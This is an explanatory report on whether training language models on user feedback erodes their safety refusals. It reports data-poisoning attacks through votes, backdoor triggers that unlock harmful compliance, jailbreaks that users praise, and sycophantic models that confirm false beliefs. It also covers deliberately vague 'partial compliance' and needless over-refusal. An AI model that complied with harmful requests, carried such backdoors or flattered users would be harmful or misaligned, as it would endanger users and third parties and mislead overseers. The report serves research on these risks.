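# Does Learning from Deployment Feedback Erode Safety Training in Language Models?

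## How user feedback gets back into a deployed model

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Before release, developers give a model safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and to avoid harmful, deceptive or reckless answers. Many developers keep adjusting the weights after release, partly by training on deployment feedback, which is any signal from real use, such as a thumbs-up, an angry follow-up message or an accepted code edit. Feedback is explicit when the user deliberately rates an answer, and implicit when the developer infers what the user thought of the answer from what they say or do next. The concern is that training on this feedback undoes the earlier safety training. Whether it can do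 so depends partly on how the model learned to refuse requests.

### How a model comes to refuse

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model may follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with more questions, about Germany and Italy. A base model also has no settled habit of refusing. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on excessive refusals, models without safety training may answer harmful prompts and do not reject harmless ones that look harmful.

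Next, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers until it responds to questions instead of extending them. OpenAI's 2022 recipe for InstructGPT, which Lambert treats as canonical, used about 10,000 examples for this stage. OpenAI then collected people's choices between competing answers and used them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score. Its training pushes the score of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the main model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and each update made high-scoring answers more likely.

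Pushed too far, that last stage produces answers that score well and help nobody, such as strings of rare tokens that happen to please the reward model. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from where it started. The standard objective is:

maximize  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is a prompt, y is the answer that the model in training, π, writes to it, and r is the reward model's score. The first term is the average score, which training raises. The second is the KL penalty. KL divergence is the average, over answers that π writes, of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x), where π₀ is a fixed reference model. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and large when π often gives answers that π₀ would almost never give. The number β sets the weight of the penalty, so a larger β keeps π closer to π₀ but limits how far training can raise the score.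 Lambert reports that most implementations still used such a penalty in 2026. The reference is usually the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning, though it can be a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) from an earlier round of reinforcement learning.

The penalty treats a refusal like any other answer, so how well it protects refusals depends on how much more reward compliance earns. Lambert derives the policy that maximizes the objective, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful request 99 times in 100, and the reward model scores compliance 0.46 points above refusal. With β at 0.1, the multiplier favours compliance by a factor of about 100, and the optimal model complies half the time. Doubling β to 0.2 cuts that factor to about 10 and compliance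 to about 9%. These figures are only an illustration, and a real training run need not reach the optimum. If the reference model is a checkpoint that has already begun to comply, the penalty keeps the new model close to that behaviour.

Developers can also skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, again measured against a reference model.

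Safety training is part of all of these stages. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta builds character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team mixes safety examples into supervised fine-tuning and adds safety pairs in a short round of DPO, which it treats as a "small patch for urgent safety and style fixes". It then runs reinforcement learning, with engagement as the main target. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which covers the Meta AI assistant, includes safety in the reinforcement learning through a separate reward model that penalizes unsafe answers to adversarial prompts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists both safety and whether users like an answer among the company's reward signals. Many products also run separate classifiers that block dangerous prompts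 and answers. These classifiers are not part of the model's weights, so someone who tests only the finished product may not notice that the model itself has become less likely to refuse.

### Three routes from the chat window to the weights

Lambert writes that by 2026 leading models go through many rounds of this training, and each new round can include data on how people used the previous version. Developers want that data because its supply grows with use, whereas the amount of paid annotation depends on the labelling budget, as Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. Developers also want data from real users because annotators who follow written guidelines may not share the public's priorities, and simulated users only approximate real ones.

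Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to kill a Python process on a server, and the model replies that it cannot help with killing. (Lambert records Claude 2.1 refusing nearly the same request in 2023.) The user taps thumbs-down and types that a process is a program, not an animal.

That exchange can become a fine-tuning example. In the method of Jin and colleagues, a language model uses the user's complaint to write a better answer. The rewrite and the original then form a pair for DPO, with the rewrite preferred, which trains the model away from the refusal. The researchers discard any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original, partly to guard against harmful follow-ups. They also used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, and found that 26.51% were renewed attempts that carried some feedback on the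 previous answer, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

For Meta's character chatbots, Nie and colleagues keep the users' messages and generate new answers to them. They filter conversations for privacy and safety, reduce the number of near-duplicates and cap any one character at 3% of the sample. They then use rejection sampling, in which a model writes several candidate answers to each remaining prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best candidate enters the fine-tuning set if its score clears a threshold. The team rebuilds this set from recent traffic for each new version. Users therefore determine which situations the model is trained on, but the standard for a good answer comes from the reward model.

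A thumbs-down can also be used without an accompanying complaint, as training data for a reward model. Han and colleagues did this with the heart emoji, or Love reaction, that Meta AI users can leave on an answer. About 0.1% of the model's messages receive one. The team labelled each message 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it had none, so nearly all the zeros reflect the lack of a reaction rather than dislike. They assembled a million of these labelled examples, over-representing messages with hearts so that they made up a tenth of the set. They then trained a classifier to estimate the chance of a heart from the answer, the user's latest message and up to ten turns of earlier conversation. During reinforcement learning, the main model wrote new answers to prompts from real traffic, and the classifier scored them alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The training also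 used a KL penalty.

A user's rating affects the probability of the answer they saw only indirectly, by updating a predictor that then scores large numbers of other answers to other people. A thumbs-down on the silly refusal about Python could lower the score of refusals in general, if the predictor responds to their apologetic tone and not to what made this one silly.

Ratings can also be used in fine-tuning. Nie and colleagues trained predictors of several user signals and used two: the chance of a thumbs-up and the chance that the user continues the conversation within ten minutes. They used these predictions to help rank candidate answers for rejection sampling, but not in the reinforcement learning reward.

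Finally, the exchange can feed a live update loop. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes one for Composer, the coding model in the Cursor editor. The company turns users' responses to the current checkpoint into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and deploys it, in a cycle that takes about five hours. Meta's character chatbots, by comparison, went through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, meaning that users react to answers from the same version of the model that the developer is about to update. It also leaves much less time to check what changed.

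The same process can apply when the refusal was correct. If the user had asked how to poison a neighbour's dog and complained about being refused, the complaint could have produced the same kind of preference pair, and the thumbs-down could have produced the same label, unless a filter or a safety reward intervened.

### Memory and prompts leave the weights alone

The weights of a deployed model normally stay frozen, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, so praising a chatbot changes them only if the developer later trains on that praise. What looks like memory is a separate store of notes on past chats, which the model reads much as it would an attached file. A system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places ahead of each conversation, likewise changes only what the model reads.

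An update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI edited the system prompt on Sunday night to soften the effect quickly, but to remove the cause it had to restore the previous version of the model. That began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

Prompts and stored notes can still make a model more or less willing to refuse. Lambert attributes the refusals of requests about Python and Linux processes partly to deployment settings such as the system prompt, and warns against blaming the training method for them. To measure what retraining did to the weights, researchers have to keep those settings the same when they test the model before and after.

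### Telling erosion from correction

Erosion means that a model refuses fewer harmful requests, or shows less of some other harmlessness behaviour, on the same test after retraining than before. Retraining can also make a model more flattering or more deceptive, but these are different kinds of harmful change, and a test of refusals will not detect them.

Some lost refusals are an improvement, and reducing needless refusals is an ordinary goal of retraining. A needless refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. The Python question, for example, contains the word "kill" and what looks like a reference to a snake. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes how needless refusals multiply when developers strengthen safety training to reject more harmful prompts.

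Measuring erosion takes two sets of prompts, one harmless and one harmful. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) defines a rate for each. The first is the probability that the model refuses a harmless prompt, and the second, the harmfulness rate, is the probability that it produces unsafe content when given a harmful prompt. A model can engage with a harmful prompt and still answer safely, so the harmfulness rate can be lower than the share of harmful prompts it doesn't refuse. The harmfulness rate also depends on who judges the answers. Al Hasan and Biswas compared two language models as judges and found that the counts of needless refusals hardly changed, but the counts of harmful answers varied substantially. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs the same judge both times.

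A hypothetical example shows why both rates are necessary. A developer tests a model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, retrains it, and tests it again. The table gives the results of the first test and three possible results of the second. In this simplified example, the model gives a harmful answer to every harmful request it does not refuse.

| Model | Harmful requests answered (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 100) | All refusals (of 200) |
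|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 5 | 30 | 125 |
| After: pure correction | 5 | 10 | 105 |
| After: pure erosion | 25 | 30 | 105 |
| After: some of each | 15 | 20 | 105 |

Total refusals fall from 125 to 105 in every case, so a developer who tracked only that number could not tell a better model from one that answers five times as many harmful requests. Tracking only refusals of harmless requests would not solve this, because that count falls in both the pure correction and the mixed case. Also, with only 100 harmful prompts, a rise from 5 harmful answers to 8 could easily be chance.

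Across 21 models with downloadable weights, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it gives unsafe answers to harmful ones (r = −0.032). On OR-Bench, a test built around borderline prompts, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B was low on both, at 0.80% and 0.16%, and Airavata-7B did poorly on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%. These results compare different models, so they don't show that the two rates move independently when a developer retrains a single model.

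*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports an experiment closer to that case. It tested two safety-training methods on 1,000 harmless prompts that widely used models tend to refuse. The base model refused 53% of them, compared with 66% after one method and 99% after the other, although the two trained models had comparable harmfulness rates. Training methods can evidently provide the same protection with very different rates of needless refusal, so a developer whose model has a high rate can correct many of those refusals without giving up any safety.

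Published accounts of live products often report only one of the two rates needed, false refusals or harmfulness. Nie and colleagues report that false refusals on user traffic fell from more than 20% to under 5% over 15 versions of Meta's character chatbots. They credit repeated feedback and retraining with correcting over-cautious safety tuning, and say each version had to pass automated safety evaluation and human adversarial testing before deployment. But they give no harmfulness rate for those versions, so their figures fit the table's pure correction and mixed cases equally well. Even both rates together would describe only the checkpoint on which they were measured. Computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, has warned that safety tests may lose their validity once a model continues learning after deployment.

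## What users reward, and how they react to refusals

Training a model on user approval shifts it towards answers users approve of. How much this could weaken its refusals depends partly on how users react when a model refuses a harmful request, and on how often they praise one that complies. Researchers can study both in records of past conversations before any retraining.

### Praise and refusals in public chat logs

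Much of the evidence comes from two public collections of chats, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M (LMSYS). WildChat's contributors used ChatGPT models for free in return for sharing their chats. LMSYS comes from the site behind Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models, so it contains more tests and edge cases than WildChat. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched both collections for implicit feedback in users' follow-up messages.

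They began by reading 109 conversations and labelling every user message after the first. A message could contain praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of complaint: rewording the request, pointing out an error without correcting it, correcting an error, or asking for something missing. Two of the researchers separately labelled about half of the conversations and agreed well on what was praise, complaint or neither (Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.74). Complaints were common, especially late in long conversations, and praise was rare.

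For larger samples, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to label the messages, and it did much worse. On whole conversations, it correctly sorted 55.4% of messages into praise, complaint or neither. When it only had to separate feedback from everything else, its accuracy was 41.6%, and it found 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback. The two accuracy figures presumably come from separate runs, because merging praise and complaint into one category can't make the same predictions less accurate. Random labelling errors tend to shrink the measured differences between praised and criticized answers, and errors that cluster on certain topics can create differences that aren't there.

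The amount of feedback found also depends on what counts as feedback. Liu and colleagues read 34 second messages from WildChat by hand and found feedback in 30 of them. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter automatic classifier to 10,000 WildChat exchanges and found no clear feedback in 82% of the follow-up messages, criticism in 17% and praise in 1%.

Using the automatic labels, Liu and colleagues drew three sets of 1,000 user prompts from each collection: prompts that led to praise, prompts that led to a complaint, and prompts chosen at random. They scored them with Perspective API, a tool that rates the toxicity of a text. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the rest. That difference alone is weak evidence about safety, because a prompt's rudeness doesn't determine whether it is dangerous. But when the researchers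 read through examples, they saw that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an improper request. Many of the praised prompts in LMSYS were jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, and the praise encouraged the model to keep going. The researchers did not measure how common these patterns were.

Liu and colleagues also report a result that seems to point the other way. They grouped the models' answers by similarity to identify refusals, then compared praised, criticized and random turns. Refusals made up about 2.5% of answers in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and their share barely differed between the three groups. They concluded that users mostly react to poor answers rather than to refusals.

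The two findings are compatible, partly because the comparison could have missed a modest difference. In 1,000 turns, a refusal rate of 2.5% is 25 refusals and a rate of 1% is ten, so a gap of several refusals between groups could easily be due to chance.

### How rare refusals can still teach the wrong lesson

The share of refusals among praised answers covers all requests, and only a small part of those are harmful. It doesn't compare how users react to refusal and to compliance when a request is harmful.

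The numbers in this example are invented. A model receives 100,000 requests, 4,000 of them harmful. It refuses half of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, and users praise 1,000 of its answers.

| Request and answer | Number | Praised | Praise rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, answered | 96,000 | 800 | 0.8% |
| Harmful, answered | 2,000 | 180 | 9% |
| Harmful, refused | 2,000 | 20 | 1% |
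| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |

Refusals are 2% of all answers and 2% of praised answers, so a comparison like that of Liu and colleagues would show no difference. Yet 180 of the 200 praised answers to harmful requests comply. The praised prompts would also be more toxic on average, but only somewhat, because four in five are harmless.

Suppose the developer trains a reward model to predict praise, much as Meta did with heart reactions, and the reward model learns these rates exactly. It scores compliance with a harmful request at 0.09 and refusal at 0.01. By Lambert's formula for the optimal model under a KL penalty of weight β, training multiplies the odds of compliance over refusal by exp(0.08/β). At β = 0.1 that factor is about 2.2, so a model that complied with half of harmful requests before training would comply with 69% afterward. At β = 0.02 the factor is about 55, and the same model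 would comply with 98%. A developer who checked the reward model only on average traffic would notice little, since 96% of that traffic is harmless.

Peng and colleagues trained reward models on 186,000 WildChat exchanges, each labeled for the satisfaction shown in the user's next message. They noticed that users sometimes complained about correct refusals, so they used a language model to find such cases and corrected about 572 of them, roughly 0.3% of the data. They also trained a reward model without this correction and tested both on pairs of answers. On sensitive prompts, where the refusal should score higher, accuracy was 90.4% with the correction and 28.5% without it. Random choice would give 50%, so the uncorrected model had learned to prefer the wrong answer. The classifier that Han and colleagues trained on heart reactions also gave valid refusals low scores.

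The correction made the reward model less accurate on harmless prompts, where the helpful answer should score higher. Its accuracy was 97.0% without the correction and 72.0% with it, so a developer who trained on the corrected version might get more needless refusals. The exact figures are also unstable, since omitting a different data-cleaning step, unrelated to refusals, lowered accuracy on sensitive prompts to 68.3%. But the drop to 28.5% was much larger, and it came from a few hundred labels.

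### Leaving, retrying and softer refusals

Users can also respond to a refusal by closing the window. Whether they stay is implicit feedback, which Meta already uses for its character chatbots.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used WildChat and LMSYS conversations to estimate how a refusal changes the chance that the user sends another message. People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model does, so a simple comparison of refused and answered conversations would mislead. Kireyev instead compared cases where the same model, given nearly the same prompt, sometimes refused and sometimes complied, because much of that variation is random. The adjustment made a large difference for some models. For Koala-13b, an early open model, it cut the raw gap from 21 percentage points to 3.

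Thirteen pairings of a model and a log had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance of another message from the user by about 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Kireyev found no clear effect in the other six. These estimates cover every prompt with even a faint moderation signal, so they mix valid refusals with needless ones.

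Users leaving in this way may help explain why Liu and colleagues found so little criticism of refusals. Their method relies on the user's next message, and someone who leaves after a refusal doesn't write one.

Users who keep chatting after a refusal aren't necessarily satisfied. In the log of risky conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, Kireyev's estimate suggested that refusals kept users around, but it was too uncertain to be confident of this. Of all the messages that followed a refusal, 41% were blank, which makes the model answer again and often produced the content it had just refused. Of the non-empty messages, 78% repeated the refused request or escalated it. A developer who treated each further message as a good sign would credit the refusal with engagement that came from people trying to get around it.

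Direct votes are less ambiguous. Kireyev cites a study by Pasch (2025) of about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes, in which refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of comparisons, compared with 36% for other responses. Pasch did not adjust for differences between the prompts that models refuse and those they answer, so some of the gap may be due to the prompts rather than the refusals.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) held the prompt constant in an experiment where 480 people in the United States judged 3,840 answers. The researchers worded each request neutrally and gave the participant a benign or malicious reason for making it. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people with. Participants then saw either a full answer or one of four alternatives: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection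 to a safer topic, or "partial compliance", which offers general information without usable detail.

Participants preferred the full answer whatever their assigned motive, which had a negligible effect on their ratings. If real users behave the same way, developers can't tell from a rating whether a refusal was valid or needless. But the participants were role-playing, and the researchers had screened every answer for harmful content, so nobody rated a truly dangerous answer.

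How a model refused mattered a great deal. Partial compliance had less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), explanations also raised average satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. Some of the dislike is therefore a reaction to how the model refuses, so a developer could regain part of the lost approval without giving out anything dangerous. Existing reward models might not encourage this approach in training. Zheng and colleagues tested six, including GPT-4o as a judge, and partial compliance often scored lowest of the four refusal strategies.

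Partial compliance is also less candid than a flat refusal. The researchers define it as looking cooperative while being deliberately vague, so users may not realize that the model has withheld something. A developer who trained hard for this kind of user approval could reduce flat refusals but make the model less honest.

### Approval of flattery and bad advice

Training on user satisfaction could also make models less honest on ordinary questions. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* were more satisfied with hallucinated answers (false ones the model had made up) than with refusals, though they liked genuine answers best.

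The evidence is stronger for sycophancy, which is telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common it is in 11 widely used models. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had ruled against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

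Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested the effects. In two, people imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Afterward, those who had talked to the sycophantic version felt about 25% more in the right than the others and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels.

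Participants liked the answers that had this effect on them, rating sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality across the three experiments. In the live chat and one of the imagined-quarrel experiments, they also reported 6 to 9% more trust in the model and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Many called the sycophantic model objective or fair, so asking users whether an answer was balanced would not reliably detect sycophancy. The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the gap may reflect a dislike of criticism. All participants lived in the United States, and the ratings came from surveys, not from thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks in a live product.

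Thumbs ratings from real users show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations with Anthropic's Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgments with the model's, or lead them to act against their own values. In one type of case, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that intelligence services were stalking them. In another, it wrote romantic messages that users sent word for word.

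Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% (about one in 1,300) of a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. To study user approval, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 classified these conversations, and in a validation test its severity ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time.

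Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, and this held across subject areas. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. The share of thumbs-up was again above average when users had come to hold a false belief. It was well below average when they had acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't their own, probably because the markers for these two cases often include expressions of regret.

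The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows whether the same users would have rated a more careful reply just as highly. Sharma and colleagues also excluded conversations in which the user had malicious aims, so their results are relevant to flattery and dependence but not to whether models stop refusing harmful requests.

They then tested whether a reward model would reproduce this preference. For 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, they generated up to 32 candidate answers each and picked the one that scored highest with a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The share of disempowering answers hardly changed as the number of candidates grew, even though a larger pool selects more strongly for a high score. A reward model with broader aims therefore neither amplified nor corrected the preference seen in users' raw thumbs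 ratings. The risk probably grows with the weight a developer gives to raw approval.

### What ratings cannot capture

Feedback contains information that is hard to get elsewhere. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models that could use it resolved 9 to 32% more cases than models without it, and language models acting as judges often failed to recognize the improvement. Liu and colleagues got more mixed results when they fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, a small open model, on answers that a stronger model had rewritten in response to complaints from LMSYS. Its score rose from 6.09 to 6.68 on a test of short questions but fell from 26.0 to about 24.5 on a longer and harder one.

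A rating can only reflect what the user knows when giving it. In the thumbs data from Claude, approval was low where users had recognized a harm and high where they had adopted a false belief without noticing. Someone who sends a breakup message Claude wrote and regrets it a week later may never go back to change the rating. Users can also miss immediate failures, and some have thanked AI agents for tasks the agents had not completed.

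Some of the harm falls on people who have no say in the rating. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider their point of view. Participants also wrote a letter to that person, and 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. The recipients would presumably have rated the advice differently. The conflict of interest is greater when the request is harmful. A user who wants to poison a neighbour's dog may well be pleased with clear instructions, and the neighbour can't rate a conversation they never see.

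Most users don't rate anything either, and the people who do are unlikely to be typical. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, describe ratings as coming mostly from the very satisfied and, more often, the very dissatisfied. They cite a live product, from their own earlier work, in which the raw ratings put quality at 34% while their corrected estimate was 83%. If that estimate is right, and if satisfaction alone decides who responds, a dissatisfied user of that product was about 9.5 times as likely to leave a rating as a satisfied one:

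0.34 = 0.83a / (0.83a + 0.17b), so b ≈ 9.5a

Here a and b are the chances that a satisfied and a dissatisfied user leave a rating.

Developers can try to correct for this, but they need to know something about who doesn't leave ratings. Morandi and Viswanathan tested their method on simulated ratings, using GPT-4 scores as the true quality of each answer. The raw average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their correction was off by 4 to 13 points when they supplied rough figures for how often people leave a thumbs-up and how far thumbs-down outnumber them, and versions without that information were off by 22 to 33. The method also estimates average quality, whereas a reward model has to learn which of two answers to a particular request is better. For harmful requests, it may have very few ratings.

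A handful of persistent users can dominate such a small group, even if no one tries to manipulate the ratings. In the GPT-3.5-turbo log with all the retries, Kireyev found that accounting for repeat users increased the statistical uncertainty more than sixfold. Drawing on more people seems to help. Peng and colleagues got consistently better reward models when the same amount of WildChat data came from ten times as many users.

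## Feedback given in bad faith

Some users try to manipulate what a model learns by slipping examples into its training data, which security researchers call data poisoning. When a developer trains on user feedback, anyone with an account can contribute such examples. The danger depends on how many examples it takes to change the model and on how far honest feedback dilutes them.

### Tay

The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016 and withdrew 16 hours later, after it had posted racist and pro-Hitler messages. Microsoft had advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, but much of the evidence suggests that people dictated tweets to it through its "repeat after me" function, which was open to anyone. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* traced many of the worst examples to this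 function. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* attributes the function to a scripted rule left over from an older chatbot library, in which case those tweets involved no learning. PromptRiskDB, a database of attacks on AI systems, instead describes the case as poisoning of Tay's training data.

Tay also made offensive claims without being told to repeat them. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. It could have learned this from users or from its original training data. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack but, as PCWorld noted, did not explain how the attack worked. Tay is good evidence that people will organize to corrupt a public chatbot, but weak evidence about what retraining on their messages does.

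### BlenderBot 3 and its trolls

Meta's BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot released to US adults in August 2022, is more informative because Meta published the conversations and the results of training on them. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the team planned to retrain the model in large batches rather than update it live, and expected to need learning methods that could withstand hostile users.

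Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, first tested such methods on simulated users. They trained a small classifier on these users' labels to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. The classifier was wrong 4% of the time when all users were honest, and 31% of the time when half were "trolls" who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

The researchers looked for bad labels by training on part of the data, predicting the labels of the rest and checking for disagreements. One filter removed individual messages whose labels disagreed with the prediction. Another also removed all messages from users whose labels disagreed too often. The table gives the classifier's error rate for three kinds of troll.

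| Training data | Trolls mislabel most messages | Trolls mark everything safe | Trolls send only unsafe messages, marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Suspicious messages removed | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Suspicious users and messages removed | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| All troll data removed (an ideal) | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record helped because trolls tend to reoffend, and a user-level method also did better on real BlenderBot messages. But against trolls who sent only unsafe messages, both filters did worse than no filter. These trolls' messages were hard to recognize as unsafe, and the data contained no correctly labelled examples of similar messages. This case is the closest to lost refusals, because someone who makes only subtly harmful requests and approves every answer that complies would leave a similar record.

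Real users were harder to sort into helpers and trolls. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. By this rough measure, they classed around 30% of participants as adversarial, and 26% of the 227,637 conversations they analysed. Publicity seems to have increased hostility, since a small advertising trial before the launch drew far fewer hostile conversations.

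Abusive users did not necessarily rate in bad faith. In adversarial conversations, paid reviewers judged 81% of the answers that users liked to be good, compared with 77% of unrated answers. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 92% and 85%. A thumbs-up was weaker evidence of a good answer in adversarial conversations than in ordinary ones, but it was still evidence, so the 30% figure probably overstates the share of bad-faith ratings by a wide margin.

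The team used the ratings to train a reward model. Removing users whose ratings differed too often from its predictions raised its accuracy only from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training it instead on about 23,000 labels from paid reviewers, a quarter as many as the user ratings, gave an accuracy of 88.8%. The team then trained a reward model on both sources and existing safety datasets, and used it to label BlenderBot's past answers as good or bad. They trained a small version of the chatbot to imitate the good answers and avoid the bad ones.

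The share of the chatbot's answers that the reward model rated good rose from 83.3% to 90.4%, but the chatbot became no safer, even though the reward model had been trained partly on safety data. In the most hostile of four groups of test conversations, the share of safe answers fell from 64.2% to 59.8%, and in the other three it barely changed. The scores are all multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests about 500 answers per group, few enough that the drop could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues suspect that the reward model's other goals outweighed safety, and that some of the answers it labelled good were unsafe.

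Adding explicit safety examples had a much larger effect. The team taught the chatbot to change the subject when a conversation turned unsafe. With a single stock reply, the share of safe answers in the most hostile group rose to 99.4%, but the chatbot used the reply needlessly in so many harmless conversations that only 39.7% of its answers there still counted as good. When the team varied the replies and added examples that discouraged them in harmless conversations, 99.6% of answers were safe and 90.4% were good. The safety figures are probably too high, because the team used the same classifier to find unsafe examples for training and to grade the results.

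For the full-size chatbot, the team also discarded good-rated examples from users whose conversations contained unsafe messages. After three rounds of training, reviewers found 0.4% of its answers inappropriate, down from 1.3%. But the conversations they reviewed were chosen for being safe, so the result doesn't show how the retrained chatbot handled hostile ones.

### Votes that plant false claims

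BlenderBot's hostile users tested its limits or sent it offensive messages. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied a deliberate attacker who, like any user, can only write prompts and vote on the answers. The attacker writes a prompt that sometimes gets a false answer from the model, then upvotes the false answer. The researchers mixed 200 such examples with 1,800 ordinary ones from a public dataset, so the attacker controlled 10% of the feedback. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on this mix with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad.

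One set of votes promoted a false claim about an animal that doesn't exist. Training on these votes raised the rate at which the model chose a false statement about the animal over a true one from 5% to 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. For invented financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities would not have revealed the attack.

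The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. The false claims about the animal and the markets did not carry over to open-ended answers, even when 40% of up to 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of answers repeated the planted claim. Switching from KTO to DPO also shrank the effect. Under DPO, Hillel and colleagues report only an 11% effect on the two-option test and false claims in 5% of open-ended answers, though they call the two methods comparable.

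Insecure code was the exception. When 10% of the examples were poisoned, the model wrote a planted security flaw into 60% of its open-ended solutions. The researchers suggest that feedback can more easily strengthen what a model can already do than make it assert something new. *FDI* (2024) had already identified user feedback as a way to poison coding assistants, a risk that earlier research on code models had overlooked.

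Hillel and colleagues did not test refusals. If their explanation is right, refusals could be closer to the code case, because safety training often leaves intact the knowledge needed to comply. But the attack works only if the model sometimes produces the unwanted answer. A model that refuses reliably gives the attacker few such answers to upvote, and a separate classifier that blocks harmful answers reduces that number further.

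The direct evidence on refusals comes from studies in which the attacker had more control over the data than a voter has. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), a 13-billion-parameter model trained with 5% poisoned feedback complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained the attacker's trigger, a hidden behaviour called a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a similar backdoor through supervised fine-tuning. Their attacker wrote whole training examples, including the harmful answers, which a voter cannot do. The model kept refusing harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so an ordinary before-and-after test would have found no erosion.

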